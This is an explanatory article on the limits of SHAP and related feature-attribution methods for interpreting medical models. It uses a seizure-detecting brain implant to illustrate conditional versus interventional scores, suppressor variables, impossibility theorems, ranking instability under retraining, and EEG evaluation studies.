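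## Does a SHAP score show how the model would behave if its input changed?

SHAP scores do not generally show what a model would output on an input other than the recorded one. An engineer who finds a high SHAP score for gamma power in a patient's mealtime alarms generally can't determine from it whether lower gamma power would have prevented them. A safety board generally can't use SHAP scores to determine what the implant would do if an electrode stopped working.

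A feature's SHAP score can differ from the change in the model's output when that feature is removed. In the two-feature example in the first section, line length had a SHAP score of 0.50, but removing it lowers the alarm score by 0.70, from 0.90 to 0.20. The SHAP score is the average of that 0.70 and the 0.30 that line length adds when gamma power is unknown.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

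The 0.20 is itself an average over stand-in values for line length, and there are two main ways to choose the stand-ins. Interventional SHAP draws the missing features from the baseline data without regard to the known ones. Conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that match the known ones. In symbols, the two value functions are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

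Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the known values, and $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the missing features, which vary over the data. Suppose line length is known to be high and gamma power is missing. Interventional SHAP uses gamma values from all recorded seconds, most of which are quiet. Conditional SHAP uses only seconds with similarly high line length, when gamma power was probably high too. The two versions agree if the features are independent.

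Researchers disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional SHAP. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the interventional version for almost all purposes, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland favoured the conditional version for risk management. They objected that interventional SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur, and so gives implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

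Readers cannot tell from the label "SHAP" on a chart which version the developer used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but used interventional ones in their experiments because those were easier to compute. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP default to the interventional version.

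### Three detectors that agree on every recording

Suppose electrodes A and B always carry identical signals. The implant measures line length at each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average reading is 0.2. During the one second we want to explain, both electrodes read 0.8, the highest value in the recordings. One detector uses the reading from A as its alarm score, another uses the reading from B, and a third uses the average of the two. All three output 0.8 for this second and give matching scores throughout the recordings, so no accuracy test on these recordings can distinguish them.

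Conditional SHAP can't distinguish them either. The two electrodes always give the same reading, so the expected output is 0.8 if the reading from A, B or both is known, and 0.2 if neither is. The electrode added first gets the whole rise of 0.6, so averaging over the two orders gives each electrode 0.3, whichever detector the developer built.

Interventional SHAP does distinguish them. For the detector that uses only A, fixing A at 0.8 gives an output of 0.8 regardless of B's value, while fixing B alone leaves the expected output at 0.2. SHAP therefore assigns 0.6 to electrode A and zero to B. To calculate these scores, the software has to run the detector on inputs that appear in no recording, such as 0.8 from A and 0.1 from B.

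| Detector uses | Conditional scores (A, B) | Interventional scores (A, B) | Output if A fails and reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0.3, 0.3 | 0, 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average of A and B | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, only the detector that uses B still catches the seizure after A fails. A safety board that saw the conditional scores might conclude that the implant relies equally on both electrodes and would still work if one failed. For two of the three detectors, that conclusion would be wrong, and the patient would go untreated if A failed.

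Interventional scores would help the board here, but the board can't use them to establish that there is a spare either. A fourth detector could use the larger of the two readings, which would keep it working if either electrode failed. Its interventional scores are 0.3 and 0.3, the same as for the detector that averages. An engineer can find out which detectors keep working under the fault by setting the reading from A to zero and running each detector once. This takes less computation than any version of SHAP and tests the fault directly.

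Conditional SHAP can credit an unused feature even when the signals aren't identical. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example with two features that are each 0 or 1, in which the model's output equals the first feature and the second only tends to match it. If they match 90% of the time and both are 1, conditional SHAP gives 0.30 to the feature the model uses and 0.20 to the one it ignores. Interventional SHAP gives them 0.50 and 0.

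Extra copies of a signal also lower the score each copy gets, as *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves for conditional SHAP. If four electrodes carried the same signal, each would get only 0.15.

The interventional version also faces a serious objection. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that it often creates combinations of values that could never occur in reality. The model has learned nothing about such inputs, so its outputs for them can be arbitrary, yet those outputs still affect the SHAP scores. This matters less for the two electrodes, because a broken wire can make A read zero while B reads 0.8. It is a bigger problem for features computed from a single channel, such as "activity" and "energy" in Vieira and colleagues' seizure detector. A broken wire would not make one of these very large and leave the other near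 zero, so the model's response to that combination is irrelevant to safety.

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs, but it needs an additional model of how the features depend on one another, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. For the 32-feature implant, someone would have to estimate how any subset of features varies given any other, and errors in that estimate would also affect the scores.

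*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between conditional and interventional scores depends on the application. Ferrea and colleagues were looking for brain rhythms that carry information about a patient's outcome, and conditional scores suit that purpose reasonably well. An engineer who wants to know how a particular detector responds to a faulty input should prefer interventional scores, or skip the scores and change the input directly.

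### A high score does not mean a rising output

The choice of stand-ins is not the only difficulty. With a single feature, the two versions of SHAP are identical, because the only subset without that feature is the empty set. The formula reduces to

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The score is the output minus the average output. It does not show whether the output would go up or down if the feature changed slightly.

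Suppose two detectors use only line length. The baseline data are quiet recordings, in which line length stays below 4 and both detectors output 0.10 on average. Line length is now 6. One detector's output keeps rising as the signal gets stronger. The other's output eventually falls, because it treats a very strong signal as a sign of patient movement.

| Line length | Rising detector | Falling detector |
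|---|---|---|
| Quiet recordings (average output) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 6 (now) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| SHAP score at 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the seizure strengthens and line length passes 7, the falling detector's output drops below the alarm threshold and the detector stops treating the patient. Yet at a line length of 6, its SHAP score is the same as the safer detector's.

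A score of zero can mislead in the same way. If a detector outputs 0.10 at a line length of 6 and 0.90 at 6.1, line length would have a score of zero at 6, even though a tiny change in the signal would trigger an alarm.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that this problem extends to models with many features and to every attribution method with two common properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output. They define linearity to mean that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score equals the score it would get from its own function alone. Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

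Reading an explanation can be treated as a hypothesis test. An engineer must decide between two descriptions of how the model responds when one feature varies within some distance of its current value. For example, the output might stay constant or it might change. The engineer sees only the attribution for the current input and may use a coin toss in making the choice.

Sensitivity is the probability of answering "it changes" when the output does change, and specificity is the probability of answering "it stays constant" when it does. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case of each over all the models under consideration. The theorem is that

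$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

An engineer who ignores the scores and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. So no way of reading the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof extends the trick behind the two line-length detectors. We can keep the model's behaviour near the present input fixed and raise or lower its output elsewhere, where some of the baseline data lie. This changes the average output and therefore the score, so we can build a model with any nearby behaviour and any score we like. In particular, we can build two models with the same score, one whose output is constant near the input and one whose output changes there. Let $h$ be the probability that the engineer answers "it changes" on seeing that score. The constant model limits specificity to at most $1-h$, and the changing model limits sensitivity to at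 most $h$, so their sum can't exceed 1.

The construction needs two assumptions. First, some baseline data must lie outside the range of changes the engineer is asking about, which is nearly always true. Second, the family of models must be flexible enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. Ferrea and colleagues and Vieira and colleagues used boosted trees, which produce steps instead of sloping lines. The theorem as stated doesn't cover boosted trees, but a similar construction works with steps.

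Because a worst case could be too contrived to matter, Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average over a simple family of one-feature models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, and for the baselines they considered, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction of change in the output for at least a quarter of the models.

They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables (on wine, credit and chess, for example) and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each, took 20 test examples, and moved one feature at a time up or down by as much as 10% of its range. This showed whether increasing the feature would actually raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They counted a positive score as a "yes" to the first question and a large score of either sign as a "yes" to the second,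 and varied the cut-off to trace every trade-off between false and missed "yes" answers.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler local methods, including LIME and the plain gradient (how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in the input), sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed near chance. None of the datasets came from a medical device, but the networks and their training were ordinary, so the failure does not depend on contrived models.

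### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee across a flexible family of models, but it does not show that SHAP's arithmetic is wrong or that every SHAP score misleads. For a detector known to be a weighted sum, like the one in the RC+S implant, an engineer can recover each weight by dividing the feature's score by the feature's distance from its average. The theorem covers only interventional SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but left it to future work.

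It also concerns the attribution for a single input. At line lengths of 5, 6 and 7, the rising detector's scores are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and the falling detector's are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Plotting the scores against line length would show the difference. Such plots work perfectly only for a model with one feature, because interactions between several features change the scores from one recording to the next, even when line length is the same. Still, a developer who presents these plots gives the board more information than one who presents a bar chart.

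Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly, by changing the input many times and recording the output. They prove that this can detect sensitivity to a feature if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Without such a limit, the queries could miss a change that occurs only within a narrow range of inputs. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs of the model detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the features more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. SHAP can also require many runs. The settings in their experiments, 500 subsets averaged over 100 background examples, imply about 50,000 runs for each explanation.

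Testing one feature at a time is much easier. The output of a boosted-tree model changes only at the values where its trees branch, so an engineer can cover a feature's whole range by testing one value in each interval between those values. For each mealtime alarm, the engineer could take the stored feature values, lower gamma power to its usual level, and run the model once to check whether the alarm score falls below the threshold.

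Querying the model directly with lower gamma power would show how it responds to that change, but not necessarily how it would respond if the patient stopped chewing. Line length would probably fall along with gamma power when chewing stopped, so lowering gamma power alone might create another input that never occurs. A better test would replace all the features that chewing affects with values recorded when the patient was at rest. With direct querying, the engineer still has to decide which changes are realistic, but also has to state them.

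### Credit for a feature that cannot change the output

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who are more critical of SHAP, call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it is not in any minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a small decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even smaller example, with two features that can each be 0 or 1.

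| | Feature 2 is 0 | Feature 2 is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature 1 is 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both features are 1, so the output is 1. Changing feature 2 doesn't affect the output as long as feature 1 stays at 1, whereas changing feature 1 raises the output to 1.5. Yet SHAP gives feature 1 a score of zero and feature 2 a score of 0.25.

We can check this by hand. If all four inputs are equally likely, the expected output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with feature 1 known, 1.25 with feature 2 known, and 1 with both known. Learning feature 1 first raises the expected output by 0.25, and learning it second lowers it by 0.25, so its SHAP score, the average of the two changes, is zero. Learning feature 2 first raises the expected output by 0.5, and learning it second has no effect, so its score is 0.25. Because the features are independent here, interventional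 and conditional SHAP give the same scores.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument to models with numerical outputs. It also addresses the possible objections that such examples are tiny and hand-picked, or that they treat class labels as numbers. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that the counterexamples exist for arbitrarily many classifiers and use a well-established definition of the Shapley value, in response to the possible objection that a different definition would avoid the problem.

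These replies show that the problem extends beyond a few odd cases, but not how often it affects models trained for clinical use. Huang and Marques-Silva also judge SHAP by a question it was not designed to answer. Learning that feature 2 is 1 does raise the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and the score reflects that. Whether this is an adequate defence of SHAP depends on what the reader wants to know. If a safety board used SHAP to find out which fault could change the implant's decision, it would get the wrong answer, because the correct answer is feature 1.

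The critics later narrowed their claim. In *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva blame the value function, not Shapley's rule. They propose replacing the expected output with value functions that respect the logic of the prediction. For example, a set of features could get the value 1 if holding them fixed guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, feature 1 would then score 1 and feature 2 would score 0, as they should.

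Such a guarantee requires either formal reasoning about the whole model or a sample of its behaviour, and a guarantee based on a sample covers only the inputs sampled. Even so, *The Explanation Game* (2025) concludes that people should stop using existing implementations of SHAP wherever rigorous explanations are paramount. That seems to include medical devices.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

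Each time developers retrain a model, its SHAP ranking of features can change even if its accuracy doesn't. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of this instability is unavoidable when features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. They checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

The theorem concerns three requirements for a ranking of features. It should be faithful, so that a feature with a higher score in a given model ranks higher. It should be stable, so that the same ranking applies to every model the training procedure might produce. It should also be complete, which here means that it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This is a different property from the completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

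The proof is short. Suppose one training run produces a detector that relies mainly on electrode A, and another produces one that relies mainly on B. A complete ranking must put one electrode first, say A. A stable ranking must then put A first for both detectors, so it is unfaithful to the one that relies mainly on B. The proof assumes only that training can produce models for which the two features have opposite orders of importance.

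Retraining a model with a different random seed reverses the ranking of two interchangeable features half the time. Caraker and colleagues measured a reversal rate of 48% for one such pair in a breast cancer dataset, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their estimates of how unequal the scores become are less accurate. At a correlation of 0.9, their formula predicts that a boosted-tree model will use the favoured feature 5.26 times as often as the other, but they measured a ratio of 1.90 with trees six levels deep.

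Their remedy, DASH, trains many models, computes each model's mean absolute SHAP scores, and averages those scores across the models. They report that with 25 or more models, reversals fall below 1% and interchangeable features get roughly equal scores. DASH gives up completeness to gain stability.

The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it does not change the deployed model, and a patient receives only one model. If half the training runs yield a detector that uses A and half yield one that uses B, DASH will score A and B equally, and the board will again be unable to tell whether this patient's implant would still work without A. The instability is more informative than the average because it shows that the data do not determine which electrode the detector depends on. A developer who notices it can design the detector to work with either.

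*RoSHAP* also uses repeated training, but takes the spread of the scores into account as well as their size. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, draw a new random sample of the data many times, retrain the model, and compute SHAP scores on the cases left out. They then combine each feature's total absolute scores into one number:

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

Here $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which feature $j$ gets no credit, $m_j$ is its median total in the other runs, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of its totals. A feature ranks high if models use it often, heavily and consistently.

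In a simulation with 1,000 features, ten of them real signals, a single SHAP run scored the strongest signal zero and ranked it 669th. With 1,000 retrained models, RoSHAP ranked it first and placed eight of the ten signals in its top 12, compared with five for the single run. Xiang and colleagues also trained three classifiers on different splits of a cancer dataset. All three classified the test cases perfectly, but their three highest-ranked genes differed.

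A score of zero for the strongest signal may still describe that one model accurately, since a tree model can ignore a useful feature if others work nearly as well. RoSHAP is therefore better for finding signals worth studying than for describing the particular model inside an implant. Even a stable score does not show that a feature carries information about the disease, because the feature may be a suppressor variable, which the model consistently uses only to cancel noise in another feature.

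### Agreement between methods is weak evidence

Attribution methods often disagree, as in the comparison by Krishna and colleagues. Running several can expose a problem, but agreement between them is less useful as confirmation. In Xiang and colleagues' simulation, the single SHAP run scored a signal at zero, but LIME ranked it second. SHAP and Integrated Gradients must agree when the model is a weighted sum and the baseline is suitable, because they reduce to the same formula. For more complex models, they may miss the same things.

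Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as 32,768 features, most of them inactive at any moment. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They then used SHAP and related methods to score each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction.

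For comparison, the researchers intervened in the language model itself by switching features off or strengthening them, and measured the change in how strongly it predicted "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For a neural-network probe, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. But when the researchers strengthened each of 116 features in turn, SHAP's ranking correlated at only 0.28 with the size of the effects. For the direction of the effects, toward "wonderful" or "awful", the correlation was −0.16, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

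This is good evidence that agreement between methods does not establish a causal effect. It is weaker evidence against SHAP, because SHAP explained the probe while the interventions tested the language model. A probe can rely on a feature that the language model barely uses to choose its next word, and a high SHAP score for that feature would then be correct. Testing SHAP's faithfulness to the probe would have required changing the features and measuring the probe's output.

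Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a phrase with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the internal features that had changed with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the AUC was 0.52, close to guessing. If the same were true of seizure detectors, SHAP would be more useful for investigating a false alarm, where some signal is present, than a missed seizure, where a signal the detector needs is missing. Results from one small language model on one task are not enough to establish that, but a developer could test it by removing known signals from seizure recordings.

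## Does a high score mean that the signal reflects the disease?

A feature can have a high SHAP score without carrying any information about the disease, because the model may use it only as a suppressor variable, to cancel noise in another feature. A feature that sounds medically plausible can also have a high score because of noise that has leaked into it. A neurologist who judges a detector by its SHAP chart may therefore reject a good detector or approve a bad one.

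### An electrode that records only noise

Suppose the implant has two electrodes. Electrode A lies near the source of the seizures and picks up brain activity plus electrical noise from the jaw muscles. Electrode B lies beside the muscles and picks up only the noise. At rest, both read 1. A seizure adds 1 to A's reading, and chewing adds 3 to both. The best detector subtracts B's reading from A's, which removes the noise and leaves the seizure signal. It raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 0.5.

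This detector is a weighted sum, with weights of 1 and −1, so each electrode's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its reading and the baseline. The scores below use the resting recordings as the baseline.

| Second of recording | A | B | Output (A − B) | SHAP score of A | SHAP score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seizure, jaw still | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
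| Chewing, no seizure | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Seizure while chewing | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

B's reading is the same with or without a seizure, so B alone cannot detect one. Yet whenever the patient chews, B's score equals or nearly equals A's in size. People chew far more often than they have seizures, and a global chart drops the minus signs, so the bars for A and B would be almost the same length.

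The chart would look even worse with more brain electrodes. If four of them picked up the same mixture as A, the detector could average their signals and subtract B's. While the patient chewed, each brain electrode would score 0.75 and B would score −3, so the muscle electrode would have the longest bar.

The detector's output is 0 both at rest and during a meal, but a reviewer who knows where B lies could easily conclude that chewing sets it off. If the reviewer made the developer remove B, the detector would have to work from A alone. It would need a threshold between 1 and 2 to catch a seizure while the jaw is still, and every meal would then set it off, because chewing raises A to 4.

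But the detector that uses only A would have an excellent chart. Its single bar would be for the electrode nearest the source of the seizures, and the chart would not show that this electrode also picks up muscle noise.

Both charts are faithful to their models. B's high score is useful to an engineer because it shows that the first detector depends on B. If B's wire broke and the electrode read 0, the output at rest would be 1 and the implant would raise an alarm continuously. But a model's dependence on a feature does not show that the feature reflects the disease.

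Keeping the minus signs would not solve the problem. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health scores in the ABCD study*, a paper on brain scans, gives an example in which one measurement equals the quantity of interest minus head motion and another equals head motion alone. Adding the two predicts the quantity perfectly, so the motion measurement gets a positive weight. A measurement that does reflect the disease can have a negative weight if it falls as the patient gets worse.

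### Where the signal is and how to extract it

Neuroscientists knew about this problem before SHAP existed. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two purposes for analysing brain recordings. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which parts of the brain produce a signal, while the designer of a brain-computer interface needs to extract the signal accurately and may not care where it comes from.

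The two purposes require different models. A forward model describes how activity in the brain produces the recordings, and its parameters show which channels contain the signal. A backward model estimates that activity from the recordings. Classifiers are backward models, so their weights specify how to extract the signal, which often involves subtracting something else in the recordings.

In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two conditions differ in the first channel but not in the second. The first channel alone correlates with the condition at 0.83, the second at 0.04, and the best combination of the two at 0.92. To reach 0.92, the classifier has to give the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. A surgeon who used these weights to choose a site would choose the wrong one. SHAP would be somewhat less misleading here, because its scores depend on each channel's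 variation as well as its weight, and the second channel varies little. But by the weighted-sum formula, the uninformative channel's bar would still be about 40% as long as the informative one's.

Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for linear models. Instead of reading the weights, the analyst computes how each channel varies with the model's output:

$$a_j = \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(x_j, f(x)\bigr)$$

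Here $x_j$ is the reading of channel $j$, $f(x)$ is the model's output, and their covariance is zero when they show no tendency to rise and fall together. The resulting set of values is called an activation pattern. If seizures and chewing occur independently, B's value is zero for the detector that subtracts B. For the detector that uses only A, B has a nonzero value because the output rises and falls with the muscle noise.

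| | Detector that uses A − B | Detector that uses only A |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm while chewing | No | Yes |
| SHAP score of B while chewing | −3 | 0 |
| Output varies with B | No | Yes |

For a safety board worried about muscle noise, the bottom row is much more useful than the SHAP scores. Computing it requires a recording of the noise, ideally one made without seizures. Many patients clench their jaws during a seizure, so even a perfect detector's output would vary with B if the recording included seizures. The pattern doesn't replace SHAP for every purpose. It gives B zero in the first detector, so an engineer could not use it to detect the broken wire.

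It is less certain how often suppressors cause trouble in real recordings. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) argued that Haufe and colleagues had chosen cases with weak signals. They took a five-minute recording from electrodes inside the skull of a patient with epilepsy, divided it into two imaginary conditions, and added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels in one condition. They trained two kinds of linear classifier and ranked the channels by weight. Channels without the added signal sometimes ranked too high, but mainly when the signal was weak, and they seldom reached the top ten.

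This is good evidence that weights are sometimes a fair guide. But the researchers had already discarded noisy channels, which might have been the strongest suppressors, and all the background activity came from one patient. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the weights are a fair guide for a given dataset.

### Tests on data with known suppressors

Nobody has a complete list of the features that reflect a disease in real patients, so researchers build artificial data in which they know the relevant features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) used 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each eight pixels by eight. The signal that separated the two classes appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners.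 A good classifier could therefore use the upper-right corner to remove the distracting pattern from the upper-left one, as the implant uses electrode B.

The researchers trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset and applied a range of explanation methods. They measured the AUC, which here is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen pixel with signal above a randomly chosen pixel without it. They also checked how many of each method's highest-scoring pixels contained the signal.

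At the strongest signal level, the classifiers were almost perfect, but many of the explanations were not. LIME levelled off at an AUC of about 0.6, not far above guessing. A version of SHAP that allows for correlated features did moderately well, and the activation pattern and a few related methods came close to a perfect score. Some of the other methods assigned more importance to the corner with only the distraction than to the corner with only the signal.

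*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses algebra instead of simulation to derive the scores that popular methods give in a two-feature problem like the one with electrodes A and B. Interventional and conditional SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. In conditional SHAP, the suppressor's score also depends on the other feature's reading.

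One version of the Shapley value did give the suppressor a score of zero. Its value function measures how well the features account for the true labels rather than the model's output. This result is consistent with Létoffé and colleagues' later view that the problem lies in the value function, not in Shapley's rule.

The same algebra undermines a common way of checking an explanation, which is to remove a high-scoring feature and see whether the predictions get worse. Removing a suppressor does make them worse, so this test would confirm that B is "important". Ferrea and colleagues' removal tests on the beta rhythm have the same limit. An association between the rhythm alone and the outcome would show that the rhythm is not just a suppressor.

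The other check is agreement between methods. *E-MDD*, a study of depression and EEG, compares DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks), Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Their rankings of 512 internal features correlate at 0.948 or more, which the study presents as a sign of reliability. But methods that all assign importance to suppressors can agree closely and still mislead a reader about the disease.

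### What would make an explanation correct?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, trace these failures to the lack of a definition of a correct attribution. Developers of attribution methods usually start with an algorithm and then look for uses, so there is no independent standard for checking a score. They propose a minimum standard called the statistical association property, which requires any feature marked as important to be statistically associated with the target, here the disease. They argue that people assume this property holds whenever they use attributions to check a model against medical knowledge, look for new biomarkers or choose a treatment.

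SHAP does not guarantee that a high-scoring signal reflects the disease. A readable model can mislead in the same way, because a simple linear detector, like the one in the RC+S implant, may also give weight to a suppressor, a signal that improves the prediction without itself reflecting the disease. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model without knowing how its training data arose. They want designers of explanation methods to find out what users need to know and define that as a formal problem before building a method, then analyse the method and test it on data with known answers.

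They also point out that users ask different questions. An engineer may want a list of every input the model uses, including B, while a doctor who asks which signals reflect the disease needs a list without B, and no current method answers both questions.

A weakness of the proposed standard is that it considers features one at a time. Suppose two electrodes normally vary independently and a seizure makes them rise and fall together. Neither reading alone would be associated with the seizure, so neither could count as important, although the detector needs both. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the information can lie in the relationship between features and leave such cases to future work. A developer can avoid this problem by making the relationship itself a feature, but only if someone has thought of it. Association is also only a minimum requirement. Muscle noise that accompanies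 seizures in the training data is associated with them, but a detector that relied on it would still fail when a patient's chewing produced similar noise.

### Tests on EEG

Attribution methods are harder to test on brain recordings than on small images, because a brain signal has a time, a frequency and a place. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) simulated brain activity and calculated what 62 scalp electrodes would record. In separate tasks, the classes differed in the timing and shape of a brief wave, in its frequency or in its location, and the researchers added noise at five levels. They trained a neural network on each task and applied 12 attribution methods.

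For time and frequency, they measured how much of the total score fell on the part of the recording that contained the signal. For location, they compared the scores with the signal's true distribution over the scalp. They also shuffled the training labels, and separately randomised the network's weights, to see whether the explanations changed. An explanation that stays the same after either change gives little information about what the network learned.

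DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activity with its activity on a baseline input, was consistently among the best methods. Saliency maps, the most common method in the reviewed EEG studies, often highlighted the right part of the signal but changed very little after the randomisation. Such a map may look convincing on a real recording even if the network has learned nothing useful.

SHAP was not among the 12 methods, but DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, so the result is mildly encouraging for SHAP. The simulation also left out many of the artefacts found in real EEG, which makes it a weak test of the suppressor problem. Artefacts are a practical concern because, according to Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 60 to 70% of studies that apply deep learning to EEG do nothing to remove them. In their earlier work, a network trained on uncleaned recordings learned from the artefacts.

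A study of real seizures produced less encouraging results. In *Evaluation of the Relation between Ictal EEG Features and XAI Explanations*, Sánchez-Hernández, Torres-Ramos and colleagues (2024) trained a separate neural network for each patient in three public databases, using two-second windows of the raw signal. For the windows that a network correctly identified as seizures, they used SHAP and LIME to score each channel. They then compared these scores with 14 standard measurements of each channel, such as its range and number of zero crossings, computed for the full signal and for three frequency bands.

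If high scores marked the channels with the most obvious seizure activity, some of these measurements should have correlated strongly with the scores. Most of the correlations were below 0.3, which the researchers class as negligible, and most of the rest were low, even for networks that performed well. Only six patients had a correlation above 0.5 for any measurement. In one of them, the network was right 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing on balanced data. Only one patient had both a high correlation and an accurate network (96%).

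The SHAP scores could still be right. No expert had marked which channels showed the seizure most clearly, so the study compared the scores with computed measurements instead of a known answer. The networks may have used the shape of the waves or relationships between channels, which those measurements miss. Still, the study shows that a doctor should not assume that the channel with the highest score has the strongest seizure activity.

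SHAP has done better at finding a large, well-known effect. When people see a face, electrodes at the back of the head record a dip about 170 milliseconds later. In *SHAP value-based ERP analysis (SHERPA)*, Sylvester, Sagehorn and colleagues (2024) trained a network to classify EEG recordings by whether people were looking at normal, blurred or scrambled faces, without giving it any information about the dip. The SHAP scores picked out a group of electrodes at the back of the head at close to the expected time. However, the researchers had cleaned the recordings by standard methods and knew what to look for when they judged the result. A developer searching for an unknown sign of disease may not have clean data and has no known answer to check the result against.

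The newest tests involve foundation models, large networks trained on many recordings and then adapted to a task. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) applies six attribution methods to several of these. One test, on recordings of periodic epileptic discharges, ranks time segments by attribution and compares that ranking with how much the model's confidence falls when each segment is disturbed. For SHAP, the rank correlation was 1.0 with one model, 0.8 with another, and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 with the other three.

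Some of these figures are not very reliable. The model with the perfect score divides a recording into five segments, and a random ranking of five would be perfect once in 120 attempts. Still, the spread suggests that a good result for SHAP on one network is weak evidence that it will do well on another. The test also measures only faithfulness to the model, so SHAP could score well by highlighting a segment full of muscle noise if the model relied on that noise.

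### What a neurologist's approval is worth

Comparing a chart with medical knowledge can still catch some bad models. For example, if the serial number of the recording equipment has the tallest bar, the developer needs to explain why. The check works best when the unwanted influence has its own bar and the expert has said beforehand what the chart should look like.

Checking scores against medical knowledge works much less well when any result would look acceptable. Developers usually choose features that the medical literature already links to the disease, so a neurologist can find a reason for whichever one ranks first. Expectations about location can also mislead. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* uses DeepSHAP to assess whether a network's scores fit expectations about where on the scalp the condition should show. High scores at the front of the head could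 fit such expectations but come from eye blinks, which are strongest at the front electrodes.

Approval is weak evidence that a detector is sound if unsound detectors often get it too. If neurologists would approve the charts of 90% of sound detectors and 60% of unsound ones, a board that initially gives a detector a 50% chance of being sound should raise that only to 60% after an approval (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). After a rejection, it should lower the estimate to 20%. These rates are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones by training some detectors on deliberately contaminated recordings and mixing their charts with the others.

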